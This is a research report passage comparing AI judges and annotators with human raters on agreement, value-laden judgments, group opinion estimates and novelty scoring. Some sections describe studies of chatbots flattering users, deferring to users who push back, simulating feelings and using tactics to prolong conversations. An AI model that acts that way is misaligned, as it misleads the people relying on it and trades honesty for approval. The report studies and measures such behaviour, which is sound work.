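The last two rows give 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It was about three times as high on texts that divided people. Disagreement among models can therefore help identify difficult items, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide where experts should look.

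Even so, the models often agreed with one another on texts that divided people. The averages in the last row imply that between 75% and 86% of the models gave the same label.

The team also set aside one coder at a time and checked how often the models matched that coder. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched the third coder on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when the other two disagreed. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third always creates a two-to-one majority, so the models matched the majority on about two thirds of those texts.

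Even experts often disagreed about the difficult texts. For two of the studies, the team recruited five political scientists who work on the topics. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where models agreed most and 60% of the time on the texts where models agreed least, when coin tosses would give 50%. These percentages are rough because there were only ten texts of each kind per study. Crowd workers agreed with one another on 60% of the easy texts and 66% of the difficult ones, so in these two studies their disagreement was little help in identifying difficult texts. Across all 14 studies, crowd workers did disagree more on the difficult texts, but they agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

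The team rewrote one codebook to see how much of the disagreement came from its instructions. The task was to decide whether a text from a study of foreign-policy deliberations concerned an adversary's domestic politics rather than military matters. The new codebook defined the terms more clearly, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

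The coders' improvement is hard to interpret, because they had helped write the new rules and were labeling the same texts a second time. The models had no such advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the rules helped. Crowd workers who used the new codebook also disagreed with one another less, but their labels were not reliably closer to the three coders' labels.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), when two AI judges disagreed about an answer, two people also disagreed about whether it was correct 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate for the remaining answers. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "hard to say" more often on questions that divided human annotators. Wang and Li found that people agreed more about news sentences when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were more certain, but the relationship was inconsistent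 for hate speech.

### What observational equivalence establishes

Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent AI models "observationally equivalent" at this kind of coding. The two agree with human coders to about the same degree and have trouble with the same texts. If that is right, a mismatch between an AI label and one person's label does not show that the AI is wrong. A developer who automatically lets the person overrule the model on contested items would often replace one defensible reading with another.

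The team got similar results when it repeated the exercise with detailed codebooks from three other projects. This makes it less likely that the results depended on the team's own codebooks, which might have favored the models because the team drafted them with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. For one of the three projects, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders at an alpha of about 0.44, close to the 0.45 at which those coders agreed with one another.

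The result is much weaker evidence about differences of value. The three coders had similar training at the same university, and they mostly judged what a text was about. Three such people may agree on a comment that would divide religious and secular readers, or women and men. An AI model can therefore be equivalent to these coders and still differ from people unlike them.

Similar average agreement can also hide a consistent lean, like the one AI labelers showed on TikTok comments about border control. Suppose people split unpredictably over 40 difficult texts and an AI model answers "yes" to all of them. The model may match each person about as often as other people do, but it will raise the estimated share of "yes" texts.

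*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about relying on overall agreement. The study examined how AI models respond when users disagree with them, and used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to label what happened to the model's original claim. With four possible labels, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two people, so by that measure the judge was about as good as a person. Yet when the two people agreed on a label, the judge chose the same one only 44.9% of the time. The two kappas come from samples of different sizes, which may explain part of the contrast. When the researchers reduced the question to whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the people's shared answer 85.2% of the time.

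Finally, agreement between AI and human labels is evidence that the AI labels are valid only if the human labels are valid too. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers often don't check this. They describe decades of human evaluations with vague criteria and missing definitions, and cite evidence that unreliable human labels can inflate the measured correlation between people and AI judges. In one popular test of how "fluent" a summary is, annotators received a definition based on grammar and good writing. In later studies with AI judges, one prompt left the term undefined and another used its own definition. A high correlation between the human and AI scores would not show what either group had measured.

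### How AI judges do when people agree

The proposed rule also assumes that AI models can safely label whatever people agree on. UPHELD, a dataset of conversations about everyday tasks such as planning a trip or fixing a printer, allows a more direct test. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to write the conversations. AI models then wrote alternative versions of each turn, and five people compared every alternative with the writer's version for content and style. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and average kappa was only 0.33.

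The team compared the AI judges' scores with whichever score most people had chosen. In this table, 1 would mean that a judge always agreed with that score.

| Agreement among five people | AI judge using a five-point scale | AI judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two chose the same score | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four did | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five did | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The AI judges did best when people were unanimous, which supports half of the rule. But the five-point judge still fell well short on those items, so agreement among people does not guarantee that an AI judge will share their view. The unanimous items were also probably easier than most, since people agreed most about two kinds of control item, random replies and close paraphrases of the writer's text.

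The low scores in the first row do not show that the contested items should go to a person. When only two of five people choose the winning score, the other three have also failed to match it, so another person from the same pool might do little better.

Part of the disagreement may come from the rubric. In one conversation, both versions give a student the answer that Janet has $3.50 left, but one also shows the working. An annotator gave them 2 out of 5 for shared content. Under the instructions, a wordier answer with all the same information should get at most 3, but a reader unaware of this rule might well choose 5. The prompts for the AI judges omitted the rule. But when the team gave the judges the full human instructions, their correlation with people fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36 for content, so missing instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

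### Estimating what a group thinks

When people differ in their values, a developer may want to know how many members of a group hold each view. Amin and colleagues treat this as a problem of estimating the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. A developer can ask members for their own judgments, called direct labels, or ask a person or an AI model to estimate how the group would judge the comment, which is called perspective-taking.

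The usual measure of an estimate's error is the average squared distance from the true share:

squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far estimates are off on average, and variance is how much they scatter. If 30% of a group finds a comment toxic, a randomly chosen member will answer "toxic" (1) with probability 0.3 and "not toxic" (0) with probability 0.7. Such labels have no bias, since their average is 0.3. But each label is either 0 or 1, so the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, which is also the variance of opinion within the group. An AI estimate is more accurate on average than one direct label whenever its squared bias plus its variance is less than the group's variance.

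Suppose the AI estimates average 50%, which gives a bias of 0.2, and their variance is 0.01. Their squared error is then 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05.

| Source of the estimate | Bias² | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct label | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average of four direct labels | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| One AI estimate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of 100 direct labels | 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

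The AI estimate is about as good as four direct labels, even though it is 20 percentage points too high on average. It is about 24 times worse than a hundred.

The calculation shows that the proposed rule would send a person the items on which a single answer is least informative about the group. Opinion varies most when a group divides evenly, and one direct label then has an error of 0.25, five times that of the AI estimate. If only 5% of the group finds the comment toxic, one direct label has an error of 0.0475, slightly less than that of the same AI estimate. Items that divide the group therefore need labels from many people or a good estimate of the group's opinion.

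Asking the AI repeatedly helps very little. If k estimates each have variance V, and γ is the correlation between their errors, the squared error of their average is:

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

With ten independent AI estimates, the error in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.041. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.0455. More repetitions cannot bring it below 0.04, the squared bias. The error of direct labels keeps falling with more labels, as long as the developer samples the group at random.

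Amin and colleagues tested the idea on 120 online comments. An average of about 55 women and 54 men had labeled each comment directly, and the team added about 15 non-binary people. Other people and a range of AI models then estimated what share of each group would find the comment toxic. For all three groups, one estimate from any of three GPT models had a lower error than one person's estimate. People tended to guess too low, and women were markedly worse than men at estimating men's judgments. For women's judgments, one AI estimate was about as accurate as three to five direct labels.

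The saving depends on the price of a direct label. The non-binary participants received $1.40 for labeling 24 comments, or about six cents per label, so an AI estimate replaces roughly 17 to 29 cents' worth of labels. Over a million comments, that is a large saving. But for 300 comments, a hundred direct labels each would cost only about $1,750 at the same rate and would be far more accurate than the AI estimates.

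### Where the AI estimates fail

AI models seem to be less accurate at predicting the judgments of narrow groups. Amin and colleagues also used DICES, a dataset in which more than a hundred people judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. All 16 models they compared made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups.

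Part of this increase may come from the measurement, because a narrower group contributes fewer of the hundred-odd ratings and its true average is therefore less certain. But that cannot explain why, for several models, the error fell in a second comparison, which narrowed from Generation Z to Gen Z men, and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that these men may be well represented in training data. The size of a group is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model estimates its views, and the developer has to check each group. The DICES data contain no estimates by people, so they cannot show whether people would have done better.

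A model can also have low error for each of two groups and still miss the difference between them. Suppose 40% of men and 60% of non-binary people find a comment toxic. A model that answers 50% for both has a squared error of only 0.01 for each group, but it estimates no difference when the actual difference is 20 percentage points. Amin and colleagues therefore compared the estimated difference between two groups with the actual one for each comment.

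On men versus non-binary people, group members' estimates correlated at 0.31 with the actual differences and had the right direction for 68% of comments. Three AI models did significantly worse, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.08. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people with little or moderate reasoning, but not with long reasoning. The evidence for a human advantage is modest, since the team compared 19 models and even the people's correlation was weak. The actual differences are also uncertain because each comment had only about 15 non-binary raters. On women versus men, the best models did at least as well as people.

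All three models that did significantly worse had reasoned before answering. Amin and colleagues found that such reasoning can lead a model to answer a different question from the one it was given. For a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that the insult was aimed at men, so non-binary people were not its target, and estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic. The actual figure was 89%. The model had applied the definition of toxicity to the text instead of predicting how people would react.

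In the cases the team examined, reasoning lowered the models' estimates. This improved the estimates from Qwen3 8B, which had averaged 79% when the true figure was 63%, but worsened those from Qwen3 32B, which had already been slightly too low at 61%. The effect may change with newer models, but for now a developer who wants to estimate people's reactions can't assume that more reasoning will help.

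### Labels that keep the disagreement

A deeper objection is that a single label, or even an accurate average, discards disagreement worth keeping. Suppose 30% of users find a comment toxic. The share may be 30% in every group, or it may be 90% in a minority that makes up a tenth of users and 23% among everyone else. The majority vote is "not toxic" and the average is the same in both cases, so neither reveals that almost everyone in the minority objects in the second. Nakamura and colleagues found that majority votes raised agreement between people and AI models, but they warn that such votes can override defensible minority readings.

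AI labelers may make contested items look more settled than they are. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in a safety dataset, and cites earlier findings that people disagree more than AI annotators do. A developer cannot recover the missing views by asking one model many times. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 12B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training cut the variance of the model's estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised their average bias from 0.009 to 0.098, so the finished model gives nearly the same answer each time, even when that answer is wrong.

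The best reply is that AI models can estimate how opinions are distributed. For a yes-or-no question, the share of a group who answer "yes" fully describes the group's answers, so a developer can store a share for each group instead of a single label. In the example, the developer would record 90% and 23%, and whoever used the data could decide how to handle the difference. A scale from 1 to 5 is harder because the model has to estimate the share who chose each score. An average is not enough, since an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

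How well models can do this is uncertain. Amin and colleagues expect their approach to extend to whole distributions but tested only averages. They cite work by Meister and colleagues in which models were better at describing the distribution of opinion than at reproducing it by playing individual people, which is a reason to ask for percentages directly. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), however, cites research showing that models generally struggle to predict human disagreement, and proposes calibrating their estimates. Calibration still requires collecting human judgments to show how far off the estimates are.

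An unclear rubric requires a different kind of record. If the codebook does not settle whether the speech about the Maldives counts, the share of coders who said "yes" does not measure anyone's values. Nakamura and colleagues suggest marking such texts as ambiguous and reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 texts are clearly about security, 600 clearly are not and 100 are ambiguous, the share lies between 30% and 40%. To do this cheaply, researchers judge the ambiguity of a random sample themselves, use disagreement among AI models to estimate ambiguity in the rest, and correct that estimate using the sample. The range may be too wide to answer the research question, but a more precise figure would depend on an arbitrary choice about the 100 ambiguous texts.

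Estimated shares still need checking against labels collected directly from each group, because a consistent bias does not show up in the AI's own answers. The people affected may also have a claim to be asked, even if the estimate is accurate. A model estimates shares only for the groups that the developer names, whereas a survey with a few background questions can reveal a division the developer has not thought of, such as between people with and without children.

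## How far do AI judges differ from people on values and taste?

A judgment is value-laden if informed people can differ on it without anyone making a factual mistake. For example, two tenants can agree that a chatbot got the law on deposits right and still disagree about whether its answer was too blunt. Judgments of taste, such as whether a sentence sounds natural, fit the same definition. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, define subjectivity in much the same way and add that disagreement alone does not establish it. One person may be wrong about the facts, or the two may have read an ambiguous rubric differently.

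Most rubrics mix value judgments with checkable ones. The rubric for the deposit question gave points for legal accuracy, which a lawyer can check, and for tone, which is a matter of judgment. Its three-to-one weighting is also a value judgment. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had experts grade business advice partly on factual and numerical accuracy and partly on whether it was concise enough for an executive. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) set rules for chatbots that people confide in. A reader can check whether a chatbot claimed to have a body or a home, but has to decide how much praise counts as flattery.

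### AI judges in eight Indian languages

The most detailed measurement of the gap comes from Microsoft Research's *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026). It covers 42 AI judges, 27 of them adapted versions of three models, but the central comparison used only five: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. These five scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, and three people also scored each answer.

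The raters used three criteria. "Task quality" meant that the text met the constraints of the task, which a reader can verify. "Linguistic acceptability" meant that a native speaker would find it grammatical and natural. "Hallucinations" meant unsupported content. The team measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

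| | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Two AI judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| An AI judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| AI–person as a share of the human level | 88% | 58% | 66% |

On the last two criteria, which the team calls subjective, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. A developer who looked only at the AI scores would have seen a normal level of agreement and no sign that people had reached a different consensus.

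Some of the team's examples from medical questions suggest that the AI judges gave credit for complete medical information, while people cared more about whether a patient could afford the treatment and whether the answer was reassuring.

The classification of the criteria is questionable, however, because whether an answer contains unsupported claims is at least partly a matter of fact, and someone with the right sources could settle many cases. People may have disagreed about hallucinations because the answers were hard to check, not because they held different values. The comparison also includes only one checkable criterion. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap on judgments that are hard to verify, only some of which depend on values.

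### One judge against one person

Researchers often compare an AI judge with the average of several people, but compare people with each other one at a time. This favors the AI, because random errors partly cancel in an average. If ρ is the correlation between two people, then replacing one person with the average of k people multiplies the judge's correlation by about:

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

For task quality, k is 3 and ρ is 0.474, so the factor is 1.24. Multiplying by it raises the AI judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, which is also what Mukherjee and colleagues found when they made the unfair comparison. The AI judges would then seem to do better than people, whose correlation is 0.474, although no score has changed. The table above avoids this by comparing individuals throughout. The team also set aside one person at a time and compared both that person and the AI judges with the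 average of the other two. The percentages were the same.

An AI judge can exceed the human level. If each person's score is a view the group shares plus random error, a judge that always gave the shared view would have a correlation of √ρ with any one person. For linguistic acceptability that is √0.357, or about 0.60, and the AI judges' 0.21 is about a third of it. An AI judge that reached 0.36 would match the human level, but it might do so by applying a somewhat different standard very consistently.

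### Why panels and training did not close the gap

If AI judges made independent mistakes, averaging several judges' scores would bring them closer to people's view. Mukherjee and colleagues tried every combination of their five judges and extrapolated to a panel of unlimited size. They report the results as angles between sets of scores. The table gives the cosines of those angles, which are correlations. Its last row is calculated from the agreement between people and assumes that further raters would resemble the three in the study.

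| Correlation with the average of two people | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| One other person | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Five AI judges, averaged | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited AI judges (extrapolated) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Five other people, averaged (calculated) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

On task quality, a panel of two AI judges did better than one person. On the other criteria, even an unlimited panel would do worse than one person. For linguistic acceptability, it would reach 0.40, compared with 0.43 for one person and about 0.62 for five people. Averaging removes the errors that differ from judge to judge but leaves their shared bias. Choosing judges from different companies may not remove that bias either. In the study's other dataset, which is medical advice, the three pairs of judges with the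 most similar scores each combined judges from different companies.

Agreement among AI judges does not establish that they agree with people. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, substitute the first for the second when judging emotional support. They argue that people cannot provide a stable standard because agreement between human raters levels off at about 0.45, while a panel of five AI judges reached 0.84. But the panel's figure comes from averaged scores, and a test against human ratings gave a correlation of only about 0.40, or 0.15 with a measure that corrects for tied scores. Those human ratings were a poor standard, since people were rating their own support and many gave themselves top marks. The team concedes that its checks do not replace a human study.

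Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on up to 5,683 human ratings and 2,935 preference pairs for the medical advice, which was in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the models gave most answers similar marks, and their scores varied only about a third as much as people's. After training, the scores varied slightly more than people's, but they were still poor predictors of which answers people would rate highest. Their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. One model reached 0.18 when the prompt included a few examples that people had rated, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.12 without examples.

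The training result is weaker evidence than the panel result. The medical dataset merges ratings from 15 annotators without recording who gave each one, so nobody can calculate how much they agreed. Some of the low correlations may come from noise in the human ratings. The trained models were also fairly small.

### Business advice for European executives

Business experts agreed more with an AI judge than with one another. Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 professionals in finance, marketing, product and general business, who wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. Six AI models answered, and two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours in all. The experts scored five qualities from 1 to 5, went through a checklist written by the task's author, and ranked the six answers by preference. DeepSeek V4 Pro then graded the answers in the same three ways.

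The team turned all three kinds of grade into rankings and compared them with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Preference | Rubric scores | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| AI judge and one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| AI judge and the experts' average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The experts agreed with each other most on the checklist, which was the easiest of the three measures to verify. The AI judge's lead over the experts was largest on the two more subjective measures, the opposite of the pattern in the Indian languages.

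Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the AI judge represents the average expert better than another expert would, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. The experts' average rubric scores ran from 3.04 for Mistral Large to 4.14 for Claude Fable 5, while the AI judge's ran from 2.72 to 4.54, a range about two thirds wider. They regard the high correlations as an artifact of this wider range. That cannot be the whole explanation, because stretching a set of scores does not change their ranking, and Kendall's tau depends only on the ranking. A more likely reason is that the AI judge made fewer random errors than a single expert, and so came closer to what the experts had in common.

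The exaggeration matters when a developer uses the scores themselves. Arnal and colleagues count a task as solved if the average rubric score is at least 3 and the answer meets at least 60% of the checklist. Mistral Large's average rubric score was just above 3 when the experts graded it, but well below 3 when the AI judge did. On the checklist, the AI judge was stricter than the experts with every model, and gave Mistral Large 27.2% where they gave it 37.8%. But it ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, so a developer who needed only the ranking could have used either set of scores. The team tested only one AI judge.

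### Why a single expert is hard to match

Part of the difficulty lies with the experts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model reproduce the scores that nine individual experts gave to business proposals based on patents. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, since the reported percentages would fit as few as eight scores. Still, if experts often change their own scores, that is another reason not to treat every mismatch with a person as the AI's error.

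Lin and colleagues adjusted the model using each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to follow. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Experts may rely on experience they cannot put into words. They also described their criteria after the original scoring, so some descriptions may be rationalizations.

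The model agreed with the experts more often on some criteria than on others. It matched their exact scores 33% to 36% of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, where the proposal itself contains much of the evidence. On competitive advantage, the need for the product and innovativeness, it matched them only 4% to 10% of the time. Random guessing would match more often than that on any scale of fewer than ten points, so the model's scores were probably consistently too high or too low. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current AI judges.

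### What judges notice and how they weigh it

An AI judge and a person may prefer different answers because they assess the answers' qualities differently, or because they give the same qualities different weights. Cao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, separated these possibilities by having 21 AI judges choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. Each judge also chose which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

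The team then estimated how much each quality counted in a judge's choices. If d is 1 when answer A has more of a quality and −1 when B does, and w is the weight of that quality, the model is:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

The constant b allows for a general tendency to choose A. Suppose b is zero, the deposit answer A is more accurate, and B is warmer. A judge with a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on warmth has a total of 2 − 1 = 1 and chooses A with a probability of 73%. If the weight on warmth is 3, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the probability falls to 27%, although the judge still considers A more accurate.

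When two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, yet all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each quality. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61, while each judge's own weights were nearly the same when estimated again from different data. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern in a small test of 23 selected cases.

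Despite the high average, judges that chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time. Apparent differences in taste between AI judges may therefore be partly disagreements about facts. The figures exclude any comparison in which a judge changed its choice when the answers were swapped, which probably removes many close calls.

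Noise in human ratings can also make people seem to weight qualities differently from AI judges. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected ratings of AI models from 151 people and three AI judges. The AI judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words it wrote, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Noise in the human ratings could explain most of this gap, because their reliability was only 0.31. At that reliability, the expected correlation would have been √0.31, or about 0.56, even if people had judged verbosity by length alone. Correcting for this raises people's correlation from 0.44 to 0.79, which leaves only a small difference from the AI judges.

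If much of the disagreement comes from how judges weight different qualities, a developer can reduce it by changing the weights, without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of individual qualities and fitted new weights to the reference labels of each of their 17 datasets. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning on all four judges compared, but with the full training data, about 35,000 pairs in all, fine-tuning was better on three of the four. Training can therefore teach a judge other people's preferences to some extent, despite the poor result on Indian medical advice.

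Only nine of the 17 datasets had labels from people, and the rest had labels from AI models or benchmarks. The labels were also inconsistent across datasets. For example, longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. New weights bring a judge closer to whichever labels the developer chooses.

### Where AI judges match people

Several studies from 2026 found that AI judges agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* is the most relevant because its rules concern values: a chatbot should not flatter users, pretend to have feelings or present itself as a replacement for human company. In Huang and colleagues' first check of the rules, six people and Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether chatbot responses broke them. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the AI judge and individual people and 0.76 between two people, which is a fair comparison because both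 figures compare one rater with another.

A second check, with 20 responses for each of nine rules, gave 0.65 and 0.73. The overall figures conceal large differences between the rules.

| Agreement on whether a response breaks the rule | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 95% | 97.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| Tactics to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% |
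| Deferring to the user | 80% | 70% |
| Flattery | 90% | 70% |

The AI judge did best when it had to recognize a particular kind of statement and worst on flattery, which requires a view of how much praise the user's message deserved. People had little trouble with flattery, so a vague rule alone doesn't explain the judge's errors. Each row is based on only 20 responses, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly on flattery, at 65% each.

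*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), a study of historical revisionism, reports an even better result. Five people and three AI judges decided whether each of 30 AI-written texts was closer to a factual account of an event or to a distorted one. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 between the AI majority and the human majority, and 0.56 among individual people. But majorities are less noisy than individuals, so a gap of this kind could appear even if the AI judges were no better than the people. If all eight raters were right 80% of the time and made independent errors, two people would agree on 68% of the texts, while the two majorities would agree on 85%.

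High agreement between AI judges and people does not always depend on combining the people's labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had AI judges and five experts score attempts to find scientific laws. The judges agreed with the experts' combined labels at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84. Comparing against combined labels favors the AI, but the judges also agreed with each expert separately, at 0.66 to 0.88. Much of the scoring rubric is checkable, though, so the result fits the pattern in the Indian languages.

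### Language, newer models or the rubric

Language may account for part of the gap that Mukherjee and colleagues found. In all eight languages, the AI judges agreed more with each other than with people, but the difference in correlation ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. Some of that range is due to chance, since there were only 144 Bengali answers and 166 Telugu ones. The AI judges' age may also matter, since GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 are much older than Claude Opus 4.6.

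Neither explanation is enough, because the same split appears with recent models and European material. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three people with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges of legal reasoning in human rights cases. The AI judges matched people 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step in the reasoning was present. On comprehensiveness, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the people, and the AI judges' scores correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. But the people agreed so little that even a judge whose scores perfectly matched their underlying shared view would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of their three scores.

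The type of rubric explains more. The good results on value-laden subjects come from studies in which people had settled much of the value question before the AI judge saw a response. Ortu and colleagues gave the judges both versions of each event and told them which was factual. Huang and colleagues, with advice from psychologists, decided that flattery and simulated feelings were bad and used the judge to detect them. They also revised the wording of the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. With the same wording, GPT-5.4's kappa with people in the second check was only 0.44, so a rubric that works with one AI judge may not work with another.

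A narrow yes-or-no question also leaves a judge less room to decide how much each quality matters than a scale for overall quality. Subasic and colleagues' AI judges came closer to people's judgments when they answered yes or no than when they used a five-point scale. A developer can therefore make many value-laden judgments safer to delegate by having people decide what counts as good and breaking that decision into narrow questions. Who is entitled to decide is a separate question. The results on flattery show that using narrow questions does not always work, because whether a response contains "too much praise" is a narrow question that still requires a judgment about how much is appropriate.

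## Can AI judges assess what is new?

AI judges did best on value-laden subjects when people had decided beforehand what counted as good. People may not have decided that yet for something new, and their criteria often shift as they see more outputs. "New" can mean that an idea is original, so it adds something to what people already know, or that an item is unfamiliar, so it differs from the items in the judge's training data and from those on which people checked its labels.

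Suppose a city shortens the deadline for returning deposits, and a chatbot correctly gives the new one. The answer is not original, but an AI judge whose training data predate the change may mark it wrong. An original idea is always somewhat unfamiliar, because it differs from what came before. A proposal that was original in 2023 may be routine in 2026, so reference labels for originality go out of date even if they were correct when assigned.

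### Why an agreement score does not carry over

An agreement score is an average over the kinds of item in the validation sample. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people on 92% of familiar items and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the sample is unfamiliar, overall agreement is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 90%. A sample of 100 would contain only about five unfamiliar items, too few to reveal the lower agreement on them. If users' questions then change until 40% of items are unfamiliar, overall agreement falls to about 79%, even though agreement on each kind of item is unchanged. The score also can't measure agreement on kinds of item that did not exist when people checked the judge.

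The judge may also rely on cues that worked only on older items. For example, a person whose paper describes a precise gap in the literature has probably read that literature, but an AI model can write such a description about almost anything.

### AI judges and experts on research questions

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared AI-written research questions with questions that scientists had pursued. The researchers used AI models to reconstruct 1,434 of the scientists' questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two AI judges scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap.

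For 50 of the reconstructed questions, two experts compared the human authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one only on non-obviousness, without knowing which was which.

| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs and the two AI judges on 52%, while an AI judge and an expert agreed on only 22% to 40%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be calculated from these figures. It is 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the AI judges, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an AI judge and an expert, so even the experts agreed only weakly on individual pairs. The clearest difference is that the experts leaned towards the human authors and the AI judges leaned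 towards GPT-5.5.

The scoring method explains part of why the AI judges favored GPT-5.5. It compared the highest of five scores for GPT-5.5 with a single score for the authors' question. A judge that ranked the six questions at random would put one of GPT-5.5's five first 83% of the time, so Gemini's 82% does not prove a preference. The method does not explain why the experts favored the authors' questions, although the second expert's 28 wins to 19 could be chance. The experts may also have recognized some of the authors' questions, because the papers came from the most cited tenth of their fields.

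The experts complained that many AI-written questions were narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini score that flaw from 0 to 3, the authors' questions averaged 0.47. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35, even though the team counted only the least narrow of its five. Gemini could therefore recognize the flaw once people had named it, but its novelty scores had not reflected it. A general preference for AI-written text does not fully explain the result, because an AI model had also worded the authors' questions.

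### One sentence in the prompt

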